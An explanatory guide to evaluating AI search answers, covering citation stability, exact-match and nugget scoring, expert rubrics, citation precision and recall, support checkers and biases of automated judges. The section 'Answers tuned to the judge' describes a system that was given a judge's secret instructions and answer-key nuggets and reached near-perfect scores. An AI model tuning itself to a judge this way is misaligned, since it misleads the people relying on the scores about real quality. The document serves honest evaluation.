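*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) measured how much the cited sites change between answers to the same query. The study sent 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. For each pair of answers to the same query, it calculated overlap as the number of sites cited in both divided by the number cited in either. If two answers cite eight sites each and share four, the overlap is 4/12, or 0.33.

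The median overlap was about 0.3 for Gemini, between 0.33 and 0.40 for SearchGPT, and 0.5 for Perplexity. Gemini cited exactly the same sites in at most one pair in a thousand. Changes to the web over nine days can't explain all of this. When Sielinski repeated the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours, the share of Gemini's citations that went to its most-cited site still varied between 5.3% and 7.7%.

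These figures don't show how often the answers changed, since different pages can support the same fact. They also come from live products, where the search and the writing vary together. A tester can separate the two by saving the retrieved passages. Running a model several times on the same passages shows how much the writing varies. Collecting passages again on another day, and running every model on the new set, shows how much variation the search adds.

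One run per query isn't enough. Suppose two models each get a particular question right 70% of the time. In a single run, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that one is right and the other wrong. A tester who searched these results for questions the small model "can't do" would find many that it usually gets right.

A test of a whole product should record the first attempt separately from any retries. When Google showed no overview, Oumi waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. That is reasonable for collecting overviews to grade, but someone who searches only once may not get one.

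Repeated runs don't make up for a small sample of queries. Running the same 100 queries ten times gives a good picture of how each writer handles those queries, but not the kinds of question the sample missed. Once a team has enough runs to see how much each writer's output varies, it usually learns more by adding queries, until it has enough to detect the smallest difference it cares about.

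## Scoring correctness and completeness

How to score an answer depends on the kind of answer the question needs. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses a different method for each type of question. Software extracts the chosen letter from a multiple-choice answer. A judge (a language model that grades answers) accepts any equivalent wording of a short answer. A form's score is the share of its blanks that match the answer key, and an essay's score is the share of the key points it covers. Search answers vary similarly, since one query may need a date and another several paragraphs.

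### Exact match

*Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) defines exact match as a score of one for an answer identical to the key and zero for any other. In SimpleQA, the key for the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 is "Michio Sugeno". A model that replies "The 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno" would score zero under exact match, even though its answer is correct.

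A less strict version counts shared words. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, recall (R) is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer, and the F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). Software usually ignores "the", so the Sugeno reply has six words, two of them in the key. That gives P = 1/3, R = 1 and F1 = 0.5. The wrong answer "Michio Kaku" also scores 0.5, because one of its two words is in the key.

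*ScalableRAG* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a language model cuts a wordy reply down to the bare answer before software compares it with the key. This lets the Sugeno reply pass, but an alternative spelling can still fail. Exact match takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it suits tests that ask for a bare name or number, but on ordinary search answers it mostly measures how briefly a model writes.

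### Right, wrong or not attempted

SimpleQA's grader compares meaning instead of exact wording, and sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Wei and colleagues gave it worked examples for difficult cases. If the correct answer is "120k", the grader should accept 115k and 124k, which both round to 120k, and reject 113k. A false statement counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. In the version of the instructions that *Cortex* (2026) prints, an incomplete answer counts as incorrect, and one too vague to make a factual claim counts as not attempted.

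The third outcome matters because accuracy alone rewards guessing. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 questions. The first answers 70, gets 63 right, and declines the other 30. The second gives the same 70 answers but guesses on the other 30 and gets 6 of them right. The second model ranks higher on accuracy, 69% to 63%, although it gives users 31 wrong answers instead of 7.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse that order. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses p points, and a refusal earns nothing. A model with probability c of being right gains c − p(1 − c) points on average by answering, which is positive only when c is greater than p/(1 + p). Accuracy sets p to zero, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. With p = 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with p = 3, only when it is more than 75% likely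 to be right. The right value of p depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which is more for a drug dose than for a football score. A tester who publishes the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals lets readers apply their own penalty.

### Nuggets

Three outcomes are too coarse for an answer that should contain ten facts. TREC assessors have scored such answers with nuggets since 2003. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe AutoNuggetizer, a program that does the same work with language models. In the 2024 track it worked as follows:

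1. The program collects the documents that an assessor or a model has judged at least related to the query.
2. GPT-4o goes through them and keeps updating a list of up to 30 facts, each at most 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o labels each fact "vital" or, if it is merely useful, "okay". The program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o compares each answer with the list and decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. It matches by meaning, so the wording can differ.

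One query from the 2024 track asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Pradeep and colleagues print five of the nuggets, with the labels that one answer received:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
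| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| Their trade led to increased internal slavery | Useful | Partly |

*Strict vital recall*, the main score in the track, is the fraction of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains. If these five nuggets were the whole list, the answer would score 2/4, or 0.5. Half credit for the partial match would raise that to 0.625. Strict recall over all five nuggets would be 2/5, or 0.4.

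A system's score can depend a good deal on what is counted. In 2025 the TREC organisers also grouped the nuggets by subtopic, and counted a subtopic as covered if the answer fully contained at least one of its nuggets. In Upadhyay and colleagues' published scores, the best system under fully human grading covered 70% of the subtopics but only 39% of the vital nuggets.

### How well automatic nugget scores agree with people

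Assessors at the US standards institute NIST took about two and a half hours per query to write a list of nuggets from scratch, and about an hour to edit a machine-written draft. Pradeep and colleagues therefore tested whether the automatic process would rank 45 systems in the same order as the assessors did.

They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ (tau). Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of pairs of systems on which the rankings agree about which is better, minus the share on which they disagree, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

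On the 36 queries for which assessors had edited the nuggets and graded the answers, τ for strict vital recall was 0.887, meaning the two methods agreed on about 94% of pairs. On 20 other queries, for which assessors had written the nuggets themselves, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Part of the drop comes from the smaller number of queries, because τ also fell to 0.826 when the researchers used only 20 of the queries with edited nuggets. The rest may be because assessors who start from a machine's draft stay close to it.

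The methods agreed much less on single queries. When the researchers ranked the systems separately for each of the 36 queries, the average τ was 0.490, so the methods disagreed on about a quarter of pairs of systems.

Averaging explains most of the difference. The edited lists had about 14 nuggets per query, roughly nine of them vital, so one disputed label moves an answer's score by about 0.11, enough to reorder many systems on that query. The same label moves a system's average over 36 queries by only 0.003, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Adding queries doesn't remove mistakes that favour the same system every time, so a judge's biases need a separate check.

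The 2025 results were similar. NIST assessors graded 20 systems by hand, and the published scores for those systems over 22 queries give a τ of about 0.82 between fully human and fully automatic grading. Upadhyay and colleagues show per-query agreement only in charts, where strict vital recall is most scattered under fully automatic grading.

A τ of 0.82 is less reassuring for someone comparing two good models. The 20 systems ranged from 0.06 to 0.39 under human grading, and any sensible method can tell the ends of that range apart. But the system that came third under human grading came seventh under automatic grading. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, argue that many machine-written nuggets are too generic to separate strong systems. Drawing nuggets from the differences between a better answer and a worse one helped on some measures. Across their methods and three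 TREC 2025 tracks, τ was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Nuggets that a model wrote from the query alone did surprisingly well, which may mean that many of the test queries don't require search.

Two grading methods can rank systems alike but give them very different scores. In 2024 the automatic grader was stricter than the human assessors, finding full matches 27% of the time when the assessors found them 36% of the time using the same edited nuggets. In 2025, with a newer model grading, all 20 systems scored higher than they had with human graders, and the leader's score rose from 0.39 to 0.48.

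Recall scores depend on the nuggets as much as on the grader. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports median strict vital recall of 0.488 on human-written nuggets and 0.155 on machine-written ones, for the same 25 queries and with the same grading model. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system's score fell from 0.461 on the human-written nuggets to 0.077 on the machine-written ones. A recall of 0.4 therefore means little by itself, and two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same nuggets and the same grader.

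For a team comparing models, the most useful compromise is to have people edit the nuggets and a language model do the matching. In 2024 this raised the average τ on single queries from 0.490 to 0.662. People also need to edit the list only once, because the team can reuse it for every model it tests.

### What recall misses

Adding text to an answer can't lower its nugget recall, even if the text is false. Suppose an answer about the lawn says that glyphosate kills grass and that selective herbicides spare most lawn grasses, then adds that selective herbicides are safe on St Augustine grass whatever the label says. The answer scores 1.0 because it contains both vital nuggets, but an owner who follows it may kill the lawn. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), the TREC team's first report on the method, acknowledges this limitation and does not assess hallucinations.

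Coverage scores don't penalise length either. Zendel and colleagues found that longer answers to the same query tended to have higher coverage, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 on one set of human rubrics and 0.72 on machine-written nuggets. The systems differed in other ways too, so length may not be the cause. But designers still have a strong incentive to use the full word limit. Irankhah and colleagues built a system that collects separate claims and turns each into a sentence, and its answers averaged 996 words under a limit of 1,024. They acknowledge that this method can produce a list of facts with weak transitions. The system's coverage was also below the track's median on the human-written nuggets.

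One response is to measure support as well as coverage. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a related task of writing reports, combines nugget coverage and the share of supported sentences into an F1 score, so padding an answer with unsupported claims lowers its score. But an answer with coverage of 0.9 and support of 0.5 gets the same F1, 0.64, as one with coverage of 0.5 and support of 0.9. The first needs fewer unsupported claims and the second needs more facts, so an engineer has to see both numbers.

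### Expert rubrics with negative points

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, usually written by someone who knows the subject. Unlike a nugget list, it can deduct points. For the glyphosate question, a rubric might give 4 points for saying that the product kills grass, 3 for suggesting a selective herbicide and 1 for telling the owner to check the label, and deduct 6 for advice to spray glyphosate over the whole lawn. An answer that suggests a selective herbicide, mentions the label and recommends spraying the whole lawn gets 3 + 1 − 6 = −2 points out of a possible 8, a score of −0.25.

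Some scoring schemes would round a negative score up to zero, which is also what a blank answer gets. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models write operational plans, keeps negative scores because rounding them up would hide the mistakes that the negative items are meant to catch. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also includes grading instructions that treat stating a false fact as worse than omitting it.

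Rubrics suit health, money and law, where some mistakes are much worse than others and an expert can list the likely ones. HealthBench, for example, uses criteria written by doctors. But an expert has to spend time writing a rubric for every query, and the rubric penalises only the harms its writer thought of. Negative items are also easy to get backwards. In *MA-Bench*, an answer passes a negative item by making the mistake it describes, and the developers had to correct the direction of 13 such items before the final version.

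### Side-by-side preference

In a preference test, an assessor reads two answers to the same query and picks the better one. Results for two models are reported as a win rate, which counts each tie as half a win. If one model wins 24 of 50 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 16, its win rate is (24 + 5)/50, or 58%. With many systems, testers often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength s and sets the chance that A beats B at s_A/(s_A + s_B). A system with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. This produces a full ranking even if some pairs were never compared directly.

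Preference judgments reflect qualities that a list of facts can't cover, such as whether the answer opens with what the user wanted to know or buries it. But an assessor who doesn't know the subject can't spot an error stated confidently, and may choose the answer with smoother prose or a neater layout. Zendel and colleagues report that in TREC 2026, one group of assessors clearly preferred the system with lower coverage. A win rate is also relative, so a model can win 58% of comparisons even when both models' answers are bad.

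What assessors do before comparing answers probably affects their judgments too. In one batch of TREC 2026 queries, they compared the answers as a whole, and in the other they first wrote nuggets (individual facts) from the documents. Someone who has just listed the facts can more easily notice a missing one. For a search feature, assessors should at least have the evidence open beside the two answers.

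### A minimum set for short search answers

A team comparing models for a search feature needs at least four scores, alongside a separate check of the citations:

- **The direct answer:** the numbers right, wrong and not attempted. This is what most users came for, and the three counts expose a model that gains accuracy by guessing. Queries with no single answer, such as how to improve a lawn, skip this score.
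- **Strict vital recall:** measured on a short list of nuggets that a person has edited. Two to five vital nuggets will do for most short answers. Without this score, a bare "no" to the glyphosate question would look complete.
- **False statements:** the share of answers with at least one, and the share with one that could cause harm. Recall can't detect these, and an average over all sentences would let nine harmless truths dilute one dangerous error.
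- **Length:** the median number of words. If one model has slightly higher recall and writes twice as much, the team can then see what the extra facts cost the reader.

Recall needs an adjustment when every model writes from the same saved evidence, because that evidence may be incomplete. If the passages contain only three of the four vital nuggets, a model that sticks to them can't have a recall above 0.75. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) reports a *transfer rate*, the share of nuggets in the retrieved text that the answer includes. A low transfer rate points to a problem in the writing. In this example, a model that conveys all three available nuggets has a transfer rate of 1, and the fourth is missing because the search didn't retrieve it.

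People need to grade only some of the answers. LiveRAG was a 2025 competition in which 70 teams answered 500 questions with the same 10-billion-parameter model. Its organisers scored all the entries automatically for correctness and faithfulness, then reviewed the top-ranked entries by hand, according to *SIGIR 2025* (2025). A team choosing a model can also review its last two or three candidates by hand, starting with the answers that the automatic judge marked wrong and a random sample of those it marked right. If the other scores are close, a preference test is worth adding at that stage, since it may show that users find one model's answers easier to use.

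## Scoring citations

Nugget scores don't show whether a reader could check an answer against its sources. To measure that, a grader works through the answer in four steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences or smaller claims, and set aside any that need no citation.
2. Fetch the text behind each citation.
3. Label how far that text backs the statement.
4. Combine the labels. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations support.

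A person or a program can do the labelling. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a useful rule of thumb, which is to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence and ask whether the result is accurate.

### The first audit and the first benchmark

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined these two measures and applied them to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, four early products. They sent each product 1,450 queries, and 34 trained annotators graded the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The products differed widely. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, while YouChat's citations supported 11.1% of its sentences.

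Annotators nevertheless rated YouChat's answers the most helpful and Bing Chat's the least. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues found a plausible cause. Bing Chat copied more closely from its sources, which makes a citation accurate even when the copied text doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution.

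Human grading took about four minutes per answer, so researchers soon automated it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that uses an 11-billion-parameter model to judge whether the cited passages imply each sentence. The model's judgements matched those of human annotators 85% of the time for citation recall and 78% for precision. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and 38.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Those models are now out of date, but researchers have kept using the benchmark. A 2025 survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted nine studies that had reused it and found only one other benchmark that researchers had used more than once.

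### Sentences or single claims

The grader first has to decide which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic", and excused only remarks about the system itself and questions to the user. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a language model decide, and discards the sentences the model excuses. Excusing more sentences usually raises recall, because the excused ones often have no citation, so a comparison of two writers needs to use the same rule for both.

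A single sentence can also contain several claims. "Glyphosate kills lawn grass, so use a selective herbicide, and keep pets off until it dries" contains three, and the cited page may support only two. *Averaging Bias* (2026) split the sentences in two large sets of summaries into claims and found an average of about five per sentence.

Scoring citations by sentence can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each get 95% of their claims right, and their errors fall at random. If one puts two claims in each sentence, about 90% of its sentences will be fully supported (0.95²). If the other puts five in each, only about 77% will be (0.95⁵). The second model scores lower only because it puts more claims in each sentence.

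Scoring each claim separately removes this effect. A grader who wants a verdict on the whole sentence can use the rule in *CLATTER* (2025), which rejects the sentence if the document doesn't support every part of it. Splitting sentences into claims also makes some errors easier to catch. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker given a complex statement whole tended to accept it on partial evidence.

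But splitting a sentence into five claims can mean five times as many checks, and the splitting program may separate "do not apply" from the name of the product. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that splitting does not consistently improve checking, and *CREDENCE* (2026) cites work showing that the best claim size depends on the checker. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) uses whole sentences because of the cost. A team comparing models can check whole sentences in most answers, then split a sample into claims to see whether the gap between the models changes.

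### What text to check against

A scorer can check a cited sentence against the passage the writer received or against the whole page behind the link. Checking the passage shows whether the writer kept to its evidence, so it suits a comparison on frozen evidence. Checking the page shows whether a reader who clicks the link would find support for the sentence. A sentence can fail the passage check but pass the page check if the writer added a fact from memory that appears elsewhere on the page.

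Pages also change, so a tester should save them when collecting the answers. Sielinski used checksums, short codes computed from each page's content, to check whether pages had later been edited.

When a sentence has several citations, the grader can judge each alone or pool their text. Suppose one page says glyphosate kills grass and another says selective herbicides spare it. A sentence that states both facts and cites both pages is fully supported, though neither page is enough by itself. Liu and colleagues and ALCE both pool the citations to calculate recall, so this sentence passes.

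The TREC organisers allowed up to 20 citations per sentence in 2024 but had assessors read only the first. Thakur and colleagues explain that this let them cover more queries with the same budget. Checking every citation can take a lot of work. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), answers to everyday questions from an agent based on GPT-5.4 had a median of 29 citation markers. However, under TREC's method, a sentence that combines information from two pages usually gets only partial credit.

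### Working out precision and recall

In TREC 2025, a citation scored 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. *Weighted precision* divides the total score by the number of judged citations, and *weighted recall* divides it by the number of sentences. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer. The first sentence has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none. The total is 1.5, so precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The uncited sentence lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

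Liu and colleagues and ALCE are stricter about partial support. A citation that backs only part of a sentence earns nothing unless the sentence's other citations supply the rest. The two methods give different scores to the same answer, and respond differently when the writer changes its citations:

| Version of the answer | TREC precision | TREC recall | Pooled precision | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
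| As above | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| First sentence gains a second citation that supplies the missing part | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| First sentence loses its only citation | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the writer reaches perfect precision by removing a link that was partly useful. This lowers recall under TREC's method, but under the pooled method recall stays at 0.33, so the writer gains precision without a penalty even though the reader loses a source.

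A cautious system can similarly raise its precision by citing only its safest sentences. In the human-graded results for TREC 2025, grilllab-gpt45-gen had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, which suggests that about two in five of its sentences had no citation. Another system, hltcoe-gpt5.searcher, scored 0.41 on both measures because it cited something in every sentence. The two measures rank these systems in opposite order, so reporting only one can make either system look better.

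A writer can also raise recall by leaving out whatever is hard to support. Gao and colleagues found an extreme case, in which returning a copy of the top search result as the answer and citing that result earns an almost perfect citation score. Similarly, at TREC 2025, the system with the best support score (0.84), no-llm-refined, fully covered only 6% of the vital nuggets, the lowest share of the 20 systems whose coverage people graded. The system with the best coverage (39%) had a support score of 0.36. A team should therefore compare support only between writers with similar coverage, or show the two scores side by side.

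Scores also depend on how the labels are defined. TREC's "full support" requires the page to back all the information in a sentence, while *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives its top label when the page backs most of it. A sentence with four supported claims and one invented claim could therefore score 0.5 under TREC's definition and 1 under *DEEPRUBRIC*'s.

### How good the checkers are

A support checker is a program that decides whether a text backs a statement. Any capable language model can do this if prompted, but developers have also trained small models only for this task. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced one with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4 at a 400th of the cost. Its developers trained it on examples written with GPT-4's help, including realistic errors.

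The same work introduced LLM-AggreFact, which is now the usual test for such checkers. It combines 11 sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives leaderboard scores from mid-November 2026. The best published model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 79.5%, and one with 9 billion scored 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines the verdicts of three models, also scored 79.5%. They estimate its margin of error at about one point either way, so small differences near the top mean little. Scores also vary greatly by material, with the leading checkers getting about 89% on one set of long answers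 to questions but only about 60% on a set of expert-written questions and their answers.

A frontier model is not clearly better than cheaper models at scoring citations. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson measured 79.6% for a general-purpose frontier model, and 78.7% and 77.8% for two cheap *decision models*, which return a choice and a probability instead of writing text. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight general models on a long report with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for judging factual support, but the margins of error of all eight overlapped. Opus cost about 27 times as much per decision as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored almost as high.

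Models with similar scores can still make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, too close to tell which was more accurate. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra.

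In a comparison of writers, checking 500 answers with 50 claims each would cost about $1.20 with Jev and $223 with Astra. Jev would miss more bad citations, but the tester can use a hand-labelled sample to correct the averages for checker error.

Using a checker to delete sentences from live answers is riskier. One of the decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's sample accepted 89.5% of supported claims and flagged 67.8% of unsupported ones. If it checked 1,000 sentences, 50 of them unsupported, it would correctly flag about 34 and wrongly flag about 100, so about three quarters of the deletions would be mistakes. Having a stronger checker or a person review flagged sentences before they are deleted would avoid many of these mistakes.

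### Whether the answer came from the page

A citation can support a sentence that the model wrote from memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the page backs the statement, and *faithful* only if the page also influenced what the model wrote. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call *post-rationalisation*.

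Whether a model relies on the cited page or on its memory matters when the facts change. Until then, a reader who clicks the link finds the right fact either way. But if a manufacturer revises the advice on a herbicide's label, a model that relies on the page will give the new advice, while one that relies on memory may repeat the old advice and cite the new label.

ALCE tested an extreme form of citing afterwards, in which ChatGPT answered without any passages and a program then attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence. On the ambiguous factual questions, these answers scored 38.3% for correctness, against 40.4% for answers written from passages, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Gao and colleagues found that the answers from memory were often right but did not resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the program to find a match.

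Post-rationalisation is harder to detect when the model adds its own citations. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for cited answers. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents, and ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for the phrase. It did so in 12% of cases when the phrase was added to a random document, 57% when the document was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55% when the model had cited the document for something else.

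These figures show how often planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it, so they don't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document with the phrase added may look like a reasonable source, which makes the 12% for random documents clearer evidence of careless matching. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding text may change how the model produces its answer, and they tested only one model.

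With frozen evidence, a tester can examine the question more directly. Suppose a writer says to wait three weeks before reseeding a lawn, and cites a page that gives that figure. The test has three parts:

1. Run the writer several times on the original passages to see how often it gives the figure and cites the page.
2. Run it again without any passage that gives the figure, as in the earlier control for memory. If "three weeks" still appears as often, the writer didn't need the page.
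3. Put the passage back with "three weeks" changed to "five weeks", and run it again. A writer that uses the page should now say five weeks, or stop citing the page for three.

The third part, which alters a detail on the cited page, is the most revealing because a model that already knows a fact may still have taken it from the page. If the model writes "three weeks" and cites a page that now says five, the citation is clearly unfaithful. The altered detail has to be plausible, since a good model might rightly reject a false claim such as "glyphosate feeds grass". Every model in the comparison should be tested this way.

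### Whether the source is any good

None of these tests measures the quality of the cited page. A writer that took its answer from the mistaken forum post on glyphosate and cited it would pass them all.

A source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a report describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers the topic, but it contradicts the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

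An answer can also cite good pages accurately but mislead because the selection is one-sided. According to *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), this can happen when a model searches repeatedly, because what it finds first affects what it looks for next and when it stops. Checking each citation can't reveal the studies that the model never read.

Even with frozen evidence, models can rely on different pages. If the passages include both a herbicide's official label and a forum post, the tester can record which one each model cites. Choosing good sources is part of writing well from search results, but a support score gives equal credit for citing either one.

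## Checking the automatic judges

Most large tests use a language model as the judge because people can't grade enough answers. At TREC 2024, human assessors graded 45 systems on 56 queries, or about 2,500 answers. Pradeep and colleagues could run their automatic grader on all 146 submitted systems and 301 queries, or about 44,000 answers.

A judge's mistakes can raise or lower every score, and a tester can correct for that. They can also shift one writer's score more than another's, which can reverse the result of a comparison.

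### Order, length and family

Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited by Leung and colleagues, found that judges can favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the judge generated it.

To test a judge for position bias, the tester shows it each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs from a small model and a frontier model this way. In 150 pairs it picks the same answer both times, 75 from each model. In the other 50, it picks whichever answer came first in 40 pairs and whichever came second in 10. If the small model's answers had always come first, the small model would have won 75 + 40 = 115 comparisons, or 57.5%, although the two models are level. Counting the 50 inconsistent pairs as ties gives each model a win rate of 50%.

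To test a judge for length bias, the tester can add sentences that only repeat what an answer already says and see whether the answer's score rises. Comparing naturally long and short answers isn't enough, because longer answers often contain more facts.

Preference for the judge's own family is harder to isolate. If a Gemini judge prefers a Gemini writer, the writer may be better, so the tester needs human verdicts on the same answers. Using another model's verdicts as the standard can bring the bias back. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, based on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on several TREC 2025 tracks. The Qwen judge came slightly closer to the official ranking on the RAG track (τ of 0.507 against 0.486). The Llama judge came closer on RAGTIME (0.539 against 0.473), where a newer Llama model produced the official scores. The differences are small, but in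 the direction family preference would predict.

Leung and colleagues' comparison of citation judges has a similar weakness. Six models drafted the labels, which a person then reviewed. Two of those six were also among the eight judges tested, and each ranked first on one of the two measures. Claude Opus 4.6, one of these two, ranked first on factual support overall, but it fell behind GPT-5.4-mini, which had not helped draft the labels, on the cases where the six models had disagreed and the reviewer had to decide. The margins of error are wide enough that this change could be due to chance.

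### Mistakes that judges share

A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Leung and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, gave the same verdict on 93.6% of 1,248 decisions. Their published scores imply that they matched the reviewed labels on only about 84% and 83% of decisions, respectively. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about 73% of decisions, but Gemini also made about five in six of GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes.

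Some of these shared mistakes probably came from the instructions. All eight judges were too strict about whether a source was relevant, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of citations when the correct figure was 79.3%. When judging relevance, they also had to consider whether the source backed the claim, so they could fail a page that was on the right subject but contradicted the claim. Clearer instructions would help more here than a larger model.

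The judges were also too strict about support. They caught 86% to nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type, but rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claim. These figures come from a single report full of deliberate mistakes, so a team can't assume its own judge will have the same error rates.

On harder tasks, accuracy may also reach a limit that larger judges don't exceed. *AgentJudgeBench* tested how well judges assess the work of agents that use software tools. On hard tasks with no reference answer, judges of every size levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy. A structured rubric improved agreement by up to 6.5 points.

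### Answers tuned to the judge

A system can also learn what a particular judge rewards. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can raise the system's scores. Their program, Crucible, writes cited reports from retrieved documents. They graded the reports with Auto-ARGUE, a judge that looks for nuggets and checks citations, on 19 requests for which people had written the nuggets without AI help. Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and judged the reports.

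The researchers then gave Crucible parts of the evaluation that should have been secret:

- **The judge's instructions.** Crucible ran the judge's own citation check on its draft sentences and dropped those that failed. Its citation support score rose by 18% to 20%.
- **The nuggets.** Crucible planned its report around the answer key, and its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%.
- **Both together.** Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

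Some of this improvement may be real, since removing unsupported sentences helps readers too. When the researchers themselves compared two of the reports, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts, but one researcher found the filtered report's citations more faithful.

The problem is clearer in the TREC 2025 results. On RAGTIME, where the automatic judge used the same kind of check as the filter, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the team's filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On the RAG track, human assessors scored the team's systems between 0.59 and 0.80 for citation precision. The tracks set different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores for the filtered versions were too similar to show which was best.

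A team choosing a writer can cause the same problem by accident. If engineers rewrite the small model's instructions until the judge's score goes up, or train the model on answers that the judge scored highly, part of the gain may disappear under another judge. The final comparison should use a different judge with different instructions, on queries and nuggets that the engineers haven't seen.

### How well a simple judge ranks systems

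According to *TREC Auto Judge*, each TREC track has picked its own judge, with little evidence that it is the best available. The Auto-Judge benchmark lets researchers run one judge on systems from several tracks and compare its rankings with the official ones. The organisers delay publishing the official scores to keep judges from learning the answers.

Farzi and colleagues' baseline judges gave each answer a single grade from 0 to 3. On the RAG track, their τ was about 0.5, which means they ordered about three quarters of pairs of systems correctly. A version of τ that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was only 0.21 for Llama and 0.33 for Qwen, so the judges were less reliable at comparing two good systems.

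On DRAGUN, a track about helping readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy, both Llama (τ = 0.395) and Qwen (τ = 0.432) did worse than a program that uses no language model (τ = 0.531). The program scores answers mainly by matching words in the query and checking length.

Automatic nugget grading did much better on the RAG track, with a τ of about 0.82. The two results cover different sets of systems, but the gap between them is far larger than the 0.02 between Llama and Qwen. Giving a judge a list of specific facts to look for probably helps more than replacing it with another model of similar size.

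### Building a validation sample

To find out how often its own judge is wrong, a team needs people to label a sample of what the judge has graded. For citation support, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the judge on every writer's answers.
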